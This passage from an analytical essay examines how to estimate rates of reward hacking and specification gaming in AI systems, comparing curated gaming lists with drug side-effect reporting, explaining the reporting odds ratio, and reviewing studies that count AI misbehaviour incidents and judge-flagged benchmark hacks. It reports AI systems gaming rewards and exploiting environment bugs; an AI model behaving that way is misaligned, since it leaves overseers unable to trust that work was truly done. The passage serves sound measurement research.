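The assessment's rating for reward hacking stays at "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring and falls to "speculative" under stricter scoring. This is a cautious result for a behaviour that many developers now measure routinely, partly because of the choice of studies. The search ended in August 2025 and mostly excluded blog posts, so the evidence does not include METR's rates for o3 or any benchmarks published since.

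The assessment also acknowledges that it chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive findings. It argues that this bias works against its conclusion, since even a favourable selection reached only "weakly plausible". That is a good reply to readers who think the verdict too timid, but the verdict could still be too generous, because unpublished negative results could have lowered it.

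### Reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but people who took the drug without trouble don't send reports. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that nobody can use the reports it receives to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

It gives several reasons, and each has a counterpart in the gaming lists. The drug may not have caused the reported event, just as some list entries may not be gaming. The agency doesn't receive a report of every event, which corresponds to the pass rate for the lists. Publicity and the time a drug has been on the market affect how many reports come in, as Krakovna's announcement did for her list. The patient and the company can also both report the same event. According to FDA slides, the agency hasn't verified the information in the reports.

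Regulators still find the reports useful. A cluster of them can lead to an urgent warning, a change to the leaflet in the box or the withdrawal of a drug. To decide which clusters deserve attention, analysts often compare reports with other reports, using the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction of interest, and b is the number that link the drug to other reactions. The numbers c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. If publicity doubles every type of report about the drug, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. If it doubles only the reports of the reaction of interest, the ratio doubles and the alarm may be false.

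The method can compare sources in the master list. On the narrow reading, seven of the 14 entries from the digital evolution anthology are environment bugs, compared with 12 of the other 48. The odds ratio is (7 / 7) / (12 / 36), or 3. With so few entries, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 10, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that evolution is especially good at finding bugs, or that the anthology's call for surprises attracted people with home-made simulators. An analyst of drug reports would treat such a ratio as a reason to investigate further.

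Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report reactions to medicines. Their main finding is that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed their initial screening rose by a factor of 1.7. They conclude that increased discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise, but they don't claim to know whether models misbehaved more often. Incidents would have risen by a factor of 4.9 if the rate of misbehaviour had stayed the same while use of AI agents doubled and users became 2.45 times as likely to post convincing evidence.

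Dividing 698 by the 3.39 million posts collected doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour, because the posts had already matched search terms for AI combined with misconduct or alarm. Calculating that rate would require the number of conversations and tasks in which a system could have misbehaved, and only the companies that run the systems have that figure.

Their work does give some evidence about the pass rate of another collection, the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on the news. They report that it contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found for the same months.

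### What a list would have to record

Readers could calculate rates of gaming from a list if its curators recorded five more things. The most important is a sampling frame, a fixed set of projects or tasks chosen before anyone knows which of them involved gaming. For example, the frame could be every reinforcement learning paper submitted to one conference, or every training run a company starts in a given month. Curators could still list an entry from outside the frame as an illustration, but it wouldn't count towards the rate.

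The curators would also need to record the number of seeds and the clean runs, in which someone looked for gaming and found none. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so each one gives a separate training run. Teams that train only a few times will miss some gaming. If the million-point bug in Q*bert turns up in a third of training runs, a team that trains three networks has about a 30 percent chance of never seeing it.

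The fourth item is how the team detected gaming and how often that method is wrong. With s and f again standing for the shares of gamed and honest runs that a judge flags, the earlier formula can be turned round to give the true rate:

r = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The judge tested by Bercovich and colleagues flagged 82 percent of runs with gaming (s = 0.82) and 5 percent of runs without it (f = 0.05). If it flagged 5.5 percent of all runs, the true rate of gaming would be about 0.6 percent, or 1.9 percent if f were actually 0.04. When gaming is rare, a small error in f can affect the estimate more than the models' behavior does.

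The last item is the class of flaw, which is needed because a fall in simulator bugs could otherwise hide a rise in leaked answers. No public collection of naturally occurring cases appears to record all five.

| Record needed | Master list | Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Bercovich and colleagues | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | None | Posts on X, not uses of AI | 1,860 benchmark tasks | Eight settings built for the purpose |
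| Clean runs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated runs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method of detection | No | Language model, checked against people on 52 posts | Language model, with spot checks | A rule for each setting |
| Class of flaw | No | Type of behaviour instead | Type of hack | Known, because the researchers planted it |
| Behaviour arose unprompted in ordinary work | Mostly | Yes | No, models had instructions to hack | No |

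No collection of natural behaviour has a denominator, so the good denominators all come from collections of staged behaviour. Bercovich and colleagues come closest to having both natural behaviour and a denominator, since nobody planted the loopholes they studied, but they measured how many tasks were open to hacking rather than how often a model hacks without being told to.

A useful sample needn't be large. If 20 projects were drawn at random from a sampling frame and checked thoroughly, the chance of finding no gaming would be 82 percent if 1 percent of projects involve it, and 0.08 percent if 30 percent do. Finding none would therefore favour the 1 percent rate by about 1,000 to 1, while finding six cases would favour the 30 percent rate by millions to one. Even if the checks missed half of all gaming, finding none would still favour the 1 percent rate by 23 to 1.
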